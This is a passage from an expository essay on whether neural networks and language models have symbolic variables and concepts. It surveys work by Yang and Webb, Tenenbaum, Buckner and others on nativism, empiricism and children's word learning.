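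They found such number variables in recurrent networks, which carry information forward from one step to the next, though the variables were graded and not perfectly exact. Small transformers solved the problem differently, by going back to the earlier items at each step instead of keeping a running count. Two networks can therefore behave alike even when only one has anything like a symbol for number, so behaviour alone cannot show whether a child has one.

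In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Yukang Yang, Taylor Webb and colleagues tested models on patterns such as ABA, in which the third item repeats the first, whatever the items are. They found that some parts of the model convert the items into something like the variables A and B, others predict which variable comes next, and others retrieve the item that goes with it. When the researchers altered the activity of these parts, the model's answers changed as predicted.

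This is direct evidence against the claim that networks have no place for structure, but it does not settle where the structure came from. Transformers have a mechanism called attention, which lets them use information from one part of a text when processing another, and this makes variables easier to learn. Language models also learn from text that people wrote, which is full of symbols and rules. The small counting networks are better evidence on this question because they did not learn from human language. But as far as the experiments show, their number variable served only one task, much as the indigo bunting's representation of north serves only steering, so it does not meet the generality constraint.

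Whether language models have concepts depends partly on the definition. Shea, in *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface*, says that if concepts are defined narrowly, as representations that combine freely, many systems might have them. But people also use these representations to run sensory simulations and imagine situations, and he thinks current language models do not do this in the same way. *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026) argues that current models succeed and fail in ways unlike any natural intelligence, and that these differences may reveal something essential about concepts.

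### Programs alongside networks

Tenenbaum (2026), in *Language Is Not All You Need*, thinks that learning patterns in language is the wrong place to begin for understanding the mind. Infants and mice build models of the world without language, and in his view brains have this ability from the start. He proposes that the language of thought consists of probabilistic programs, programs that include random choices. A program about tug-of-war, for example, could give each player a strength at random and let the stronger team win. Someone who learns that Ann's team beat Ben's can use the program to work out how strong Ann probably is.

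In this proposal, a language model is used only to translate sentences such as "Ann is stronger than anyone on Ben's team" into lines of the program, and Bayesian inference does the reasoning. Tenenbaum expects a fairly small language model to be enough, since it would not have to reason.

His case rests partly on the uneven abilities of language models. He notes that in December 2025 a leading model got a perfect score on a difficult mathematics contest for American high school students, but less than 75 per cent on one for eight- and nine-year-olds. Such examples date quickly, and models have improved a great deal since. His argument from infants and mice does not depend on these examples, because it is about how natural minds develop.

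The proposal does not explain how anyone acquires a new primitive. The researchers write the language that the programs are written in, so the proposal has the same limits as other Bayesian models. A neural network is more promising here, because its intermediate units can come to represent things that nobody supplied a symbol for.

### Buckner's moderate empiricism

Cameron Buckner gives the fullest recent defence of empiricism in *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines* (2023). Like Locke and Hume, he accepts that people are born with general faculties such as perception, memory, imagination and attention. His moderate empiricism denies only that the mind starts with knowledge or concepts of particular subjects. He thinks that critics of neural networks often attack a more extreme version, on which the mind starts with almost nothing. He suggests that engineers can make networks more capable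 by adding parts that correspond to the faculties.

Buckner also uses networks to explain how people form general ideas, a question on which Locke and Berkeley disagreed. A convolutional network alternates between detecting features, such as an edge at a certain slant, and discarding details, such as exactly where the edge was. After many layers, it can respond similarly to triangles that differ in size, position and angles. A network that runs in the other direction can generate particular triangles. On this account, a general idea represents what remains when the network has removed the differences, rather than picturing one triangle.

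This is a good answer to Berkeley, and it does not require a built-in concept of triangles. But a network's response to triangles is not a thought about triangles unless other parts of the system can combine it with other representations, for example to think that no triangle has four sides. The faculties Buckner adds are meant to help with this.

By Margolis and Laurence's definition, Buckner is still an empiricist, because the innate faculties he proposes are general. A nativist can reply that some supposedly general designs are not. Convolutional networks, for example, look for the same feature everywhere in their input. This suits images, because objects keep their shape when they move, but it would be a poor way to learn about smells. The argument is weaker against the transformers that learned to recognise the chicks' object without this design.

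The training data can also reflect abilities that the network lacks. A camera on a child's head points at whatever interests the child, and adults tend to talk about what the child is looking at. Vong and colleagues acknowledge that the child's actions and attention contributed to their model's success. If the recordings were shaped by a preference for objects and an understanding of what other people are attending to, a model that learned from them does not show that a child could learn without these abilities.

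A network's success can still refute one kind of nativist argument, the claim that something cannot be learned without innate assumptions. A network that learns what "ball" refers to without innate assumptions about word meanings is a counterexample, as is one that learns to recognise an object from new angles without innate assumptions about objects. Children also hear far more language than the model received, an estimated 2 million to 7 million words a year compared with about 225,000 in its data. But showing that a general learner could do something does not show that children do it the same way.

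Comparing mistakes is a stricter test than comparing scores. The networks and chicks did worse on the same viewpoints, which is some evidence that they learned in similar ways. The model's mistake with "hand" suggests a similar test for word learning. A child who learned as the model does, and mostly heard the word while playing in a sandpit, should take it to mean sand. If children in that position still take it to mean hands, they must be using something the model lacks, such as where an adult is pointing or a readiness to treat a hand as a thing with a name.
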